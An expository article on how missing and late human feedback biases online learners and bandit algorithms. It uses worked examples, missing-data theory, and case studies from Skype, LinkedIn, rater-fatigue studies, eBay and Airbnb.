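# Missing and delayed human feedback as a source of bias in online learning

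## What are missing and late feedback, and when do they bias a learner?

In online learning, each new piece of feedback can change the next decision. A news site learns this way when it uses the clicks on one headline to choose the next, and so does a chatbot whose developers keep adjusting it to users' ratings. The feedback is often a human judgement, and people do not have to give one. Many users close the window without rating anything, and some patients in a clinical trial never return for the follow-up appointment. Feedback is missing if it never reaches the learner, and late if it arrives only after the learner has made further decisions.

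Missing and late feedback can both be harmless. They bias a learner when the people who answer, or who answer quickly, judge differently from those who don't, because the learner then works from the average judgment of the people who have answered instead of the average for everyone.

### The learning loop and the bandit problem

Suppose an assistant program can answer questions in either a short, direct style (A) or a longer style that includes an explanation (B). For each question, the program picks a style, sends the answer, waits for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and updates its estimate of how well that style does. It then uses the new estimate to pick a style for the next question. Statisticians call this an adaptive experiment because earlier results guide later assignments. Such experiments have become central to recommendation systems, digital advertising and clinical decisions, according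 to *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026).

The usual mathematical model of the loop is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and gets feedback only on the one it chose. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) has the learner pick an arm a at each of T steps. Each choice produces a reward Y from a fixed but unknown distribution that belongs to that arm. The reward represents the human judgement as a number, whether or not the learner sees it. In the example, it is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. The average reward of arm a is μ(a). If style A satisfies 70% of users and style B 60%, then μ(A) = 0.7 and μ(B) = 0.6, so A is the best arm and the gap between the two is 0.1.

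Regret is the total reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best arm:

R(T) = T × μ(best arm) − [μ(arm chosen at step 1) + … + μ(arm chosen at step T)]

Every answer in style B adds 0.1 to the regret. If a learner tries both styles and then uses A almost exclusively, its regret levels off. If it settles on B, it satisfies one fewer user in every ten conversations, on average, for as long as it runs. This is called linear regret, because the total grows in proportion to the number of conversations. Regret is calculated from the true rewards, including those the learner never sees, so it can grow large without appearing in the learner's own records.

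To find the best arm the learner has to try the others often enough. A common method is the upper confidence bound (UCB), a rule that picks the arm whose average reward could plausibly be highest given the data so far. In the version that Mahrooghi and colleagues adapt to missing rewards, an arm's score is the average of its observed rewards plus a bonus,

√(α log T / 2n),

where n is the number of rewards the learner has observed from that arm and α is a constant that the designer sets. An arm with few observations gets a large bonus, so the rule keeps returning to it until the evidence against it is solid.

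Even when every user gives a rating, a bandit learner gets feedback only on the style it chose. This gap is manageable because the learner's choice probabilities are known. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses them to construct unbiased estimates of the payoffs of all actions, including those not played. But when a user ignores the rating buttons, nobody knows how likely that user was to give a rating.

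### Silence as an endless delay

Let O be 1 if a decision receives feedback and 0 if it does not. The probability that O = 1 for a given decision is its response propensity. The judgement Y exists in either case: the user who closed the window was satisfied or was not, and only the learner's record has a blank. (Silence is a different problem from mistaken feedback, in which a judgement does arrive but misstates what the person thinks, and which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, sets apart as the harder problem of "response bias".)

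Let the delay D be the number of steps between a decision and the arrival of the human's judgement on it. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) allows D to be infinite, in which case the learner never observes the reward. Missing feedback is then feedback with an infinite delay, and O = 1 exactly when D is finite. The paper's simplest example is packet loss, where a network drops some messages, so the delay is zero with some fixed probability and infinite otherwise.

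A judgement that is still on its way is missing for now, and the learner usually cannot tell it from one that will never come. In Lancewicki and colleagues' example from web advertising, the system learns of a click at once, but learns that a user has decided against clicking only when the user leaves the site or enough time has passed. So one can read O as "has arrived by now" and use the same formulas for late and missing feedback. The remedies are less interchangeable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, call missing values "a very extreme form of delay" and warn that findings about delayed outcomes may not carry over to outcomes that never come.

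### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. The scheme goes back to Donald Rubin, who observed in a 1973 draft, *Missing at Random*, that most articles on missing values assumed the gaps were "missing at random" and ignored their cause. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) then worked out when an analyst may ignore the cause. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* starts from the idea that every data point has some likelihood of being missing. For an online learner, the data points are judgements, which can be missing in three ways.

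Feedback is missing completely at random (MCAR) if its arrival is unrelated to the situation, the decision and the judgement. In the standard example, a power cut wipes out an hour of ratings. The remaining ratings are a fair sample of all of them, so the loss slows learning but doesn't bias it. However, if outages always happen at the evening peak and evening users ask harder questions, the lost ratings are not MCAR.

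Feedback is missing at random (MAR) if its arrival is unrelated to the judgement once the recorded circumstances are taken into account. For example, paid raters who judge the assistant's answers might skip many of the hard questions because these take too long. Their feedback is MAR if the difficulty of each question is recorded and, among equally difficult questions, they skip good and bad answers at the same rate. Such gaps can still bias the overall average. If half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the assistant gives good answers to 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, the true average is 60%. But if raters judge half of the easy questions and a tenth of the hard ones, 73% of the answers they judge are good, even though the average within each level of difficulty is still correct.

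Feedback is missing not at random (MNAR) if its arrival depends on the judgement it would report, even after accounting for the recorded circumstances. Mahrooghi and colleagues describe a platform that recommends articles and overrates its recommendations because users who find an article irrelevant leave the site without giving feedback. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) define the response propensity as the probability that the reward is observed (O = 1) given the state, the action and the reward itself. In their medical example, a patient skips the questionnaire about how he feels because he feels worse. The average observed reward then generally differs from the true average, even among patients in the same recorded state on the same treatment.

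Whether missing feedback is MAR or MNAR depends partly on what the platform records. For example, disappointed readers may leave within seconds without giving feedback. If time on the page fully explains the link between their disappointment and their silence, the missing feedback is MAR when the platform records that time and MNAR when it does not.

Authors use these labels loosely, so they need checking in every paper. Chen and colleagues assume rewards are "missing at random", but in their simulations patients' rewards go missing with one fixed probability per treatment arm. The label is defensible because the arm is recorded. Within each arm, though, the rewards are missing completely at random in Rubin's terms. This does not bias either arm's average, so the results don't show what happens when hard cases or unhappy people drop out. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random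 Rewards* (2025) errs in the other direction. Whether a reward is observed there depends on the user's context and the item's position on the screen. The system knows both, so Rubin would have called these rewards missing at random.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, note that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and that later authors used "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's own definition covers only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors required the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. In one exchange of letters, Heitjan called a data set with no gaps missing at random, and Diggle objected that the chance of recording a value had depended on the value. The broader sense is the useful one for a learner that will go on collecting feedback, because future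 gaps matter as much as present ones.

### How large the bias is

The simplest thing a learner can do with silent cases is to ignore them and average the rest. The error of this naive average has an exact formula. Because O is either 0 or 1, the product YO equals Y for people who reply and 0 for people who do not, so the average among those who reply is

E[Y | O=1] = E[YO] / P(O=1).

Subtract the true average E[Y] from both sides and use the fact that E[O] = P(O=1):

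E[Y | O=1] − E[Y] = (E[YO] − E[Y] E[O]) / P(O=1) = Cov(Y,O) / P(O=1).

The numerator is the covariance between people's judgements and whether they reply, which is positive if satisfied people reply more often and negative if dissatisfied people do. The denominator is the share of people who reply. Meng derives the same identity for a finite population and stresses that it is pure algebra, so it holds whatever the reason people don't reply.

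Rubin's classes fit into the formula neatly. Under MCAR the covariance is zero. In general it splits into two parts for any recorded circumstance X,

Cov(Y,O) = E[Cov(Y,O | X)] + Cov(E[Y | X], E[O | X]),

and MAR removes only the first part. The second remains whenever the circumstances that lower satisfaction also change the reply rate, as they did with the hard questions. Under MNAR the first part is usually there as well. It need not be: Wei and colleagues remark that patients who feel well may also under-report, and if the two ends of a scale fall silent to the same degree, the errors can cancel in the average. Nobody should count on it.

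When users can only be satisfied or dissatisfied, the covariance is Cov(Y,O) = μ(1 − μ)(p₁ − p₀), where μ is the true share of satisfied users, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond.

Back to the assistant. Suppose that a wrong answer in the short style is easy to spot and annoys people enough to complain, so that 30% of the dissatisfied users of style A reply, against 10% of the satisfied ones. With the long style, 10% of each group reply. Out of 1,000 conversations in each style, the learner can expect this:

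| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Satisfied users who reply | 70 | 60 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 400 |
| Dissatisfied users who reply | 90 | 40 |
| Replies in all | 160 | 100 |
| Visible satisfaction | 43.75% | 60% |
| True satisfaction | 70% | 60% |

The formula gives the same result. For style A, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.042 and the share who reply is 0.16. Dividing gives −0.042 / 0.16 = −0.2625, which is the drop from 70% to 43.75%. For style B, the covariance is zero. The learner compares 43.75% with 60% and picks the worse style. Style A also gets more replies, so the learner can't tell from the counts that style A's figure is the unreliable one.

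The mistake arose because the bias differed between the two styles, not because few users replied. Had satisfied and dissatisfied users of style B replied at the same rates as those of style A, B's visible satisfaction would have been 33%, and A would have kept its lead. With a yes-or-no judgement, the visible odds of satisfaction are the true odds multiplied by p₁/p₀, so a ratio that is the same for both styles shifts both figures but preserves their order. The order flips when the ratio differs enough between the styles. In this example, if style B's satisfied and dissatisfied users reply equally often, the order flips once style A's dissatisfied users reply about 1.6 times as often as its satisfied ones. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that the bias can even run in opposite directions on different arms. On a scale with more than two ratings, the order can flip even when the reply pattern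 is the same for both styles. Suppose everyone gives one style three stars out of five, while 55% of users give another style one star and the rest give it five, for an average of 2.8. If users who would give five stars reply three times as often as everyone else, the second style appears to average 3.8.

The table also describes late feedback if "who reply" is read as "who reply within a day". Suppose every user eventually answers, but complaints arrive quickly and praise slowly. After a day, the learner's figure for style A is 43.75%, and it rises to 70% only as the slow replies arrive. If the length of the delay is unrelated to the judgement, the learner has to wait, but the delay doesn't bias the average.

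### Why more data does not help

An average of n replies is subject to chance error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and to an error of Cov(Y,O) / P(O=1), which does not depend on n. After 1,000 conversations in style A, the usual 95% interval around the visible average runs from about 36% to 51%, and after 100,000 it runs from 43.0% to 44.5%. Both intervals exclude the true 70%, and the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the problem to error bars that cover only sampling error when they should cover total error.

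Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". He rewrites the covariance formula as a product of three factors,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between judgement and reply, f is the share of the population that replies, and σ is the spread of the judgements. What counts is the share who reply, whatever their absolute number. His own case is the 2016 presidential election in the United States. From a large survey he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it, which looks like nothing. With replies from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, that correlation is enough to produce an error of about two and a half percentage points, and a truly random sample of about 400 people would have done as well. The correlation for style A in the example is −0.25, fifty times as large.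 Millions of further conversations would leave both it and the 16% reply rate exactly where they are.

An online learner makes this worse because it uses the mistaken average to decide what data to collect next. Even with complete feedback, changing the assignment of arms partway through an experiment complicates the analysis, and *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* reports that many data scientists stay with uniform sampling for fear of bias. Uniform sampling also helps when replies are missing, because it leaves as many conversations in style A as in style B, and an analyst who later surveys some of the silent users can correct the comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that missing outcomes complicate the final analysis of a fixed clinical trial, but in an adaptive trial they also change which treatment the next patient gets.

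How much missing feedback harms a learner depends on the rule it uses to choose. The greediest rule that Chen and colleagues examine gives every patient the treatment with the highest current estimate, and once it has settled on one treatment, the estimate for the other never changes again. An assistant that worked like this would drop style A early and collect no more evidence about it. UCB keeps trying style A, but the replies still come from the same lopsided group. By a rough calculation with the bonus given earlier and α = 2, UCB would use style A in about 1,900 of 100,000 conversations and satisfy about 9,800 fewer users than if it had always used style A. Doubling the number of conversations would roughly double the loss, so regret is linear, although UCB keeps regret low when all the feedback arrives. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that linear regret can occur even when feedback is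 missing at random.

The assistant's operator would have trouble noticing this. While the program still uses both styles equally, 50% of the ratings on the dashboard are positive and 65% of users are satisfied. After it has moved to style B, 60% of the ratings are positive, but only 60% of users are satisfied. The reply rate also falls, from 13% to 10%, but the operator could easily assume that users have less to complain about.

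## Why do raters, trainers and feedback channels fall silent?

The assistant's reply rate fell from 13% to 10% because the assistant had changed its style. An operator with only those two figures could equally have blamed a logging fault, tired raters, or raters who could not decide. These causes differ in how strongly the silence depends on the situation, and therefore in how much they mislead a learner. Users who rate only when they feel like it are a separate case, because the people discussed here have been asked for feedback and some have already answered.

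### Lost records

A rating can be lost before it reaches the learner. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) traces this loss in Skype, Microsoft's calling application, which asked users to rate a random selection of calls. The application stores each record on the user's device and uploads it when the network allows. It drops records when its storage is full, and it loses others when the phone shuts it down in the background. On the server, a program joins the records of each call by their identification numbers and discards those whose numbers are wrong. Late records can also be lost, because most analysis systems do not tolerate delays of more than a day.

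These losses fall mostly on bad calls, so they bias the data as well as reducing it. A weak connection degrades both the call and the upload of its records, and a crash can erase every record of the session. Analysts could correct for this if connection quality were recorded, but Gupchup and colleagues found it hard to estimate network quality accurately in those conditions. Skype sent user ratings before other records, which protected the ratings but not the information needed to interpret them. In an experiment on headsets, the ratings arrived reliably, but many records of who wore a headset did not.

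A feedback channel can also drop ratings depending on how high or low they are. When Skype tested a new design for its rating screen, ratings seemed to improve by 8%. However, a bug had stopped the new version from submitting poor ratings, and the two versions differed by 13% in how many records they lost. After engineers fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, the difference in ratings disappeared. The feedback was missing not at random (MNAR), without any user choosing to stay silent.

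An imbalance of that kind is fairly easy to detect. In an A/B test, a platform shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. If the numbers of users on record depart from the planned split by more than chance would explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, give the test that LinkedIn uses:

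χ² = (n_A − E_A)² / E_A + (n_B − E_B)² / E_B,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of users on record and E_A and E_B are the numbers that the planned split predicts. If nothing is wrong, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and it exceeds 12.1 in only about one experiment in 2,000. That corresponds to the threshold in Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, p < 0.0005. The company's platform withholds an experiment's results until the experiment has passed.

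*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide on Lukas Vermeer's website, describes a real site that split its visitors equally between an old page and a new one, but recorded 9,463 on the old page and 7,681 on the new. With 8,572 expected on each, χ² is about 185. The new page took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. Among recorded visitors, 2.51% of those who saw the new page did what the site wanted, against 2.48% for the old page. If the 1,782 missing visitors gave up and left, the new page's true rate was 2.04%, and the small apparent gain was an 18% loss relative to the old page.

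About 6% of Microsoft's experiments had a mismatch when the company counted them. At LinkedIn, the rate was once about 10% among "triggered" experiments, which include only users who reached the feature under test. According to Vermeer's guide, no other company is known to have published a rate. Both figures include mismatches caused by faults in assigning users to groups, so lost records account for only part of them. The figures also date from 2018 and 2019, although *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) still relies on the same test.

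The direction of the error depends on which users' data goes missing. When Microsoft's news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards on its page from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall, because the users who liked the new version best clicked so much that a filter classified them as bots and removed them. In the note-taking program OneNote, a bug deleted the records of new users who gave up on the old three-screen introduction, so the old introduction looked more engaging than the new single screen. At LinkedIn, a better job recommender made some "passive" job seekers active, but the experiment covered only passive ones, so the recommender's successes dropped out of the data.

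Equal reply counts do not rule out bias, however. In the earlier example, 1,000 conversations in each style produced 160 replies for style A and 100 for style B. That difference gives a χ² of 13.8, which would trigger Microsoft's alarm. If 16% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users of style B had replied, each style would have had 160 replies. The test would have found no difference, but the learner would still have picked the worse style.

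In a Skype experiment on video quality, Gupchup and colleagues lost over 10% of the video records in both groups. The surviving records, from some 30 million observations per group, showed no significant change in how long the picture froze. When they filled in the missing records under a favourable assumption about the new version, freezing fell by 2.47%, but under an unfavourable assumption it rose by 2.43%, so they declared the experiment inconclusive. From simulations like these, they set 5% as a tolerable loss for most Skype experiments, provided that both groups lose records at the same rate.

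A bandit learner keeps changing the planned split, so it needs a more elaborate check. Vermeer's guide explains that the expected numbers then depend on the learner's strategy and the data it has seen so far, so simple totals are not enough. The chi-squared test's guarantee holds for only one look at the data, but *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a sequential version for experimenters who want to monitor continuously. An operator can distinguish lost replies from people who never replied with a method from Skype, in which each device numbers its records and the server counts the gaps.

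### Tired raters

People who have agreed to give feedback may quit, slow down or stop paying attention. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue among people whose feedback trains reinforcement learning programs (*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*). Most of the evidence comes from annotation work, and much of it concerns the quality of answers rather than missing answers.

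Raters most visibly fall silent when they abandon a task. Of the 2,742 online workers who took part in a fact-checking task in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), 11% finished, 14% failed a quality check and 75% gave up. An earlier task with fewer questions had a lower abandonment rate. But almost everyone who gave up did so at the first statement, so the prospect of the work probably deterred more people than fatigue did. Dropout was lower in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), where about half of the workers who started a session completed all five pages. Another 21% completed only one page, but that page was an aptitude test, which some of them must have failed.

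*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches over about two months, and the software recorded the time of every label. The median interval between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students. Agreement among the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

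Fatigue doesn't fit the timing well. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They spent no longer on tweets they agreed on than on tweets they disagreed on. The time between the first and last student's labels for the same tweet predicted agreement better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. That interval averaged less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect coursework, since the later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester. Almost no labels were missing at the end, but they came late enough that a learner waiting for them would have gone weeks without feedback.

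One late rater can disrupt training, as happened in an experiment Kaufmann and colleagues describe, where a single person departed from the usual schedule.

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) shows fatigue within a working day. It analysed repeated labels for two image collections, with 196,446 and 16,000 tasks, on a professional platform. Workers were more likely to disagree with the majority when the image was ambiguous, and also as their shift went on. The platform assigned tasks at random, which is a useful safeguard because tired workers are then no more likely than fresh ones to face a hard image, and any answers lost to tiredness are unrelated to the image.

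An online learner can't randomize in this way, because it produces its behaviour as it goes. Trainers tire over a session while the learner improves, so the newest behaviour, which most needs judging, gets less feedback. Records of how long each rater had been working would help analysts allow for this, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that data on people's preferences between AI answers usually lack time on task, breaks and workload. They also hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that strain changes which answers raters prefer. If many raters work under the same strain, averaging their labels would not remove this effect.

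Hospitals have studied a similar decline for longer. Prescribing software alerts clinicians to allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and they can accept or override each alert. A clinician who dismisses an alert unread has responded to it without judging it. According to the systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Bryant and colleagues found that physicians at two university hospitals overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts, or 93%. Topaz and colleagues found that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

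It is less clear why clinicians stop responding. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used health records to test two explanations: overload from the amount and complexity of work, and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites figures from earlier research that would fit either explanation. Acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit, and by 10% when the number of repeated alerts rose by 5%. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses in British hospitals who saw more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more than those who saw fewer than 10. Part of that evidence is self-reported, and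 all of it comes from one point in time.

These patterns are a problem for a system that learns from clinicians' responses. A patient who takes many drugs probably sets off many alerts, so careful responses would be scarcest for the most complicated patients. The number of alerts is recorded, but it is harder to know how many clinicians ignored an alert out of fatigue and how many read it and found it useless. The allergy review attributes high override rates to alerts that are not specific enough.

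### Raters who decline to choose

Some interfaces let people abstain. Raters who compare two AI answers often use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and the public comparison site Arena has offered a tie button. Other developers use scales with an even number of points, which force a choice. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers have often reduced even finely graded answers to a binary signal for training a reward model, which predicts human judgements and then helps to train another model. He adds that the effect of small interface changes is not well studied. This is also true of abstention options, which developers describe more often than they report who uses them.

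"About the same" needs different treatment from "cannot tell" because it is a judgement, and it goes missing only if the developers discard it. Suppose raters compare one pair of answer styles 100 times and call 80 ties, with 15 votes for the first style and 5 for the second. In another pair there are 10 ties, with 60 votes for the first style and 30 for the second. If each tie counts as half a vote for either side, the winners get 55% and 65%. If the developers discard the ties, the winners get 75% and 67%. The same styles win either way, but discarding the ties makes the first pair look more lopsided than the second, and a reward model trained on the remaining votes would learn too large a difference between the styles in the first pair.

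In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a trainer watches recordings of a program playing video games and marks its moves as good or bad. Trainers may also answer "cannot tell", or skip the rest of a recording once they feel they have given enough feedback. Both options are meant to save the trainer time, and neither trains the program. "Cannot tell" is presumably most common for moves whose merits are hard to see, while skipping always removes the end of a recording. The program therefore receives the least feedback on subtle moves and late ones.

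A skip may even reveal the missing judgement. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators labelling hateful comments on news articles could skip an article if they considered it irrelevant to hate speech or did not want to deal with it for personal reasons. Nobody used the second reason. Annotators who skip an article as irrelevant probably expect few hateful comments below it, so hateful comments are likely to be more common under the articles that remain. Skips for personal reasons would have raised the opposite concern, that the most upsetting material goes unlabelled.

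Developers also create gaps in feedback when they discard judgements they distrust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared AI answers on a five-point scale. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgements because the pairs were incomplete or the participants had failed attention checks or behaved oddly. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, and they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Because "slightly better" judgements were less consistent, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This makes the test less noisy but excludes close calls.

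Forcing every rater to choose doesn't solve the problem, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of behavioural research on this. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that much of what developers treat as preference is noise. It also means that the removed annotators answered differently from those who stayed, so removing them was not neutral. An abstention button at least lets raters register their uncertainty, provided that someone saves the abstentions.

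### When trainers have less and less to say

People who train a program step by step tend to give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) offer two explanations in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The trainers may be tired, or their feedback may depend on how the learner already behaves, so that they stop praising what it now does routinely.

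Their experiment tested whether feedback has that dependence. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After each step they moved a slider between −50, for punishment, and 50, for reward, with "do nothing" at zero. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds it was "bad" (it cut across the green squares), "alright" (it took a safe detour) or "good" (it took the shortest safe route), depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared the feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same for all three groups:

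| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog rewarded the same step that the other two groups punished. Only the "bad" group differed reliably from the others. Everyone gave this feedback at the same point in the session, so fatigue can't explain the difference. The experiment shows that the dog's earlier behaviour can change the sign of feedback, but not that progress makes trainers fall silent, because the workers had to respond after every step.

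MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people reward an action by its advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. The reward for the right move would therefore shrink as the learner improves. If the right move is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, a learner that makes the right move half the time receives 5 for it. That reward falls to 1 when the learner is right 90% of the time and to 0 when it is always right. A mistake at 90% would still receive −9.

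This kind of silence depends on what the trainer thinks of the move. Suppose a learner gets 90 of 100 moves right, and its trainer comments on every mistake but on only 9 of the right moves. Nine of the 19 comments are positive, about the same share as if the learner had got half its moves right and the trainer had commented on all of them. A learner that treats feedback as a fixed score can unlearn what it knew. In a demonstration by MacGlashan and colleagues, a robot using such a method had learned to stay put near a ball after receiving many quick rewards. When it later received a single reward for staying, it drove off, because the smaller reward had lowered its estimate of what staying was worth.

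To tell fatigue from satisfaction, an experimenter would have to make feedback optional and separate the effects of time from those of the learner's progress. One group of trainers could work with a learner that never improves. If their feedback still dwindled, progress could not be the reason. Another group could train a learner that improves as usual until the experimenter secretly swaps it for a beginner. Trainers should then start commenting again if they had stopped because they were satisfied, but not if they were tired. Ordinary logs may also help, since a satisfied trainer stops praising familiar successes but still reacts to new mistakes, whereas a tired one ignores both.

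## How do users who give feedback differ from those who do not?

Unlike trainers and paid raters, who have agreed to give feedback, customers of an online platform decide after every purchase, stay or song whether to give any. Their ratings alone can't show how the silent customers differ. If 99% of ratings are positive, the platform may have pleased nearly everyone, or most dissatisfied customers may have stayed silent. Researchers therefore need evidence about the people who said nothing. On eBay, they drew it from the pattern of silence between buyers and sellers. Airbnb paid silent guests to write reviews, and Yahoo asked listeners to rate songs picked at random.

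### Silent buyers on eBay

After an eBay auction, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) examined 51,062 auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of the sales and sellers on 77%, and 99% of the buyers' comments were positive.

The method depends on both sides being able to comment. Both stayed silent in nearly 12% of sales, compared with about 7% expected if a buyer's silence were unrelated to the seller's. Dellarocas and Wood assume that traders either report their experience truthfully or say nothing. Their simplest model also assumes that only a trader's own experience affects whether that trader comments. Under these assumptions, the extra cases in which both stayed silent must come from sales that disappointed both sides. Dellarocas and Wood use the frequency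 of each combination of comment and silence to calculate how many traders were disappointed and how often those traders said so. By this calculation, 81.5% of buyers were satisfied.

Traders also respond to each other's comments, which could make silences coincide for a different reason. A second model therefore takes account of who commented first and when. It gives these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance of reporting it if the seller has not commented |
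|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

True satisfaction was therefore about 20 percentage points lower than the rate visible in buyers' comments. Nearly all the difference came from mildly dissatisfied buyers, who were common and almost never commented. On these figures, only about 37% of the buyers who didn't comment were satisfied.

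Some buyers seem to withhold feedback because they fear retaliation. A seller could rate a buyer only once, so a buyer who had already received a positive rating no longer had to fear a negative one. After receiving a positive rating, very dissatisfied buyers became about 2.5 times as likely to report at any given moment. Mildly dissatisfied buyers became less likely to report, apparently because they were reciprocating.

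The estimate of 79% satisfied depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Both traders might stay silent because a coin was too cheap to bother about, and the models could misclassify this as shared disappointment. Some buyers may also post praise out of politeness after a mediocre deal. Comparing negative feedback with formal disputes gives a rougher check that needs no model. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), 0.39% of 44 million American sales in October 2011 received negative feedback, while 1% led to a formal dispute. Even if every negative rating concerned a disputed sale, about three in five disputed sales received no negative rating.

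This supports the view that complaints go missing, but it fits poorly with the estimate that 79% of very dissatisfied buyers report their experience (95% interval 52% to 97%). The two sets of sales are nine years apart and cover different goods, so reporting habits may have differed.

In a further version of the model, Dellarocas and Wood also found that buyers were more likely to report a bad deal if the seller already had negative ratings. Buyers were less likely to comment on sellers with high scores, whether the deal went well or badly. A learner that compared sellers by their ratings would therefore have the most trouble detecting failures by sellers with clean records.

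Biased ratings can still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, used eBay's records to fit a model of how buyers learn about sellers, and found that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type is above 95%. Telling good sellers from bad ones is easier than measuring satisfaction, since bad sellers can attract visibly worse feedback even when most complaints are missing. Telling sellers apart is harder when they are close in quality and their customers have different feedback habits, as with the two answer styles in the earlier example.

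### Paying Airbnb guests to review

Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings without reviews. If a guest had not written a review within eight or nine days of leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder by email. For a randomly chosen half of the listings, the email also offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review.

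The coupon raised the share of these guests who wrote a review from 24.2% to 37.0%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. A drop of 0.07 stars looks trivial, but the lower average mixes the extra reviews with those that guests would have written anyway. The average of the extra reviews alone is about

(0.370 × 4.41 − 0.242 × 4.48) / (0.370 − 0.242) ≈ 4.28 stars,

provided that the coupon discouraged nobody and did not change what the other guests wrote.

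Most of the extra reviews were favourable, but they were more often middling than reviews written without a coupon. About 49% of the extra reviews gave five stars, compared with 63% of the others, and the share with three stars was about twice as high. One-star ratings were equally rare in both groups, at under 2%. This resembles the pattern on eBay, where mildly dissatisfied buyers stayed silent.

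Even with the coupon, 63% of the guests wrote no review. If all the guests who ignored the ordinary reminder would have given the same average rating as those whom the coupon persuaded, the average for everyone in the experiment would be about 4.33 stars. The true average may well be lower, because guests who had complained to Airbnb during their stay were still less likely than others to write a review. These averages don't describe Airbnb as a whole, because the experiment left out guests who reviewed promptly.

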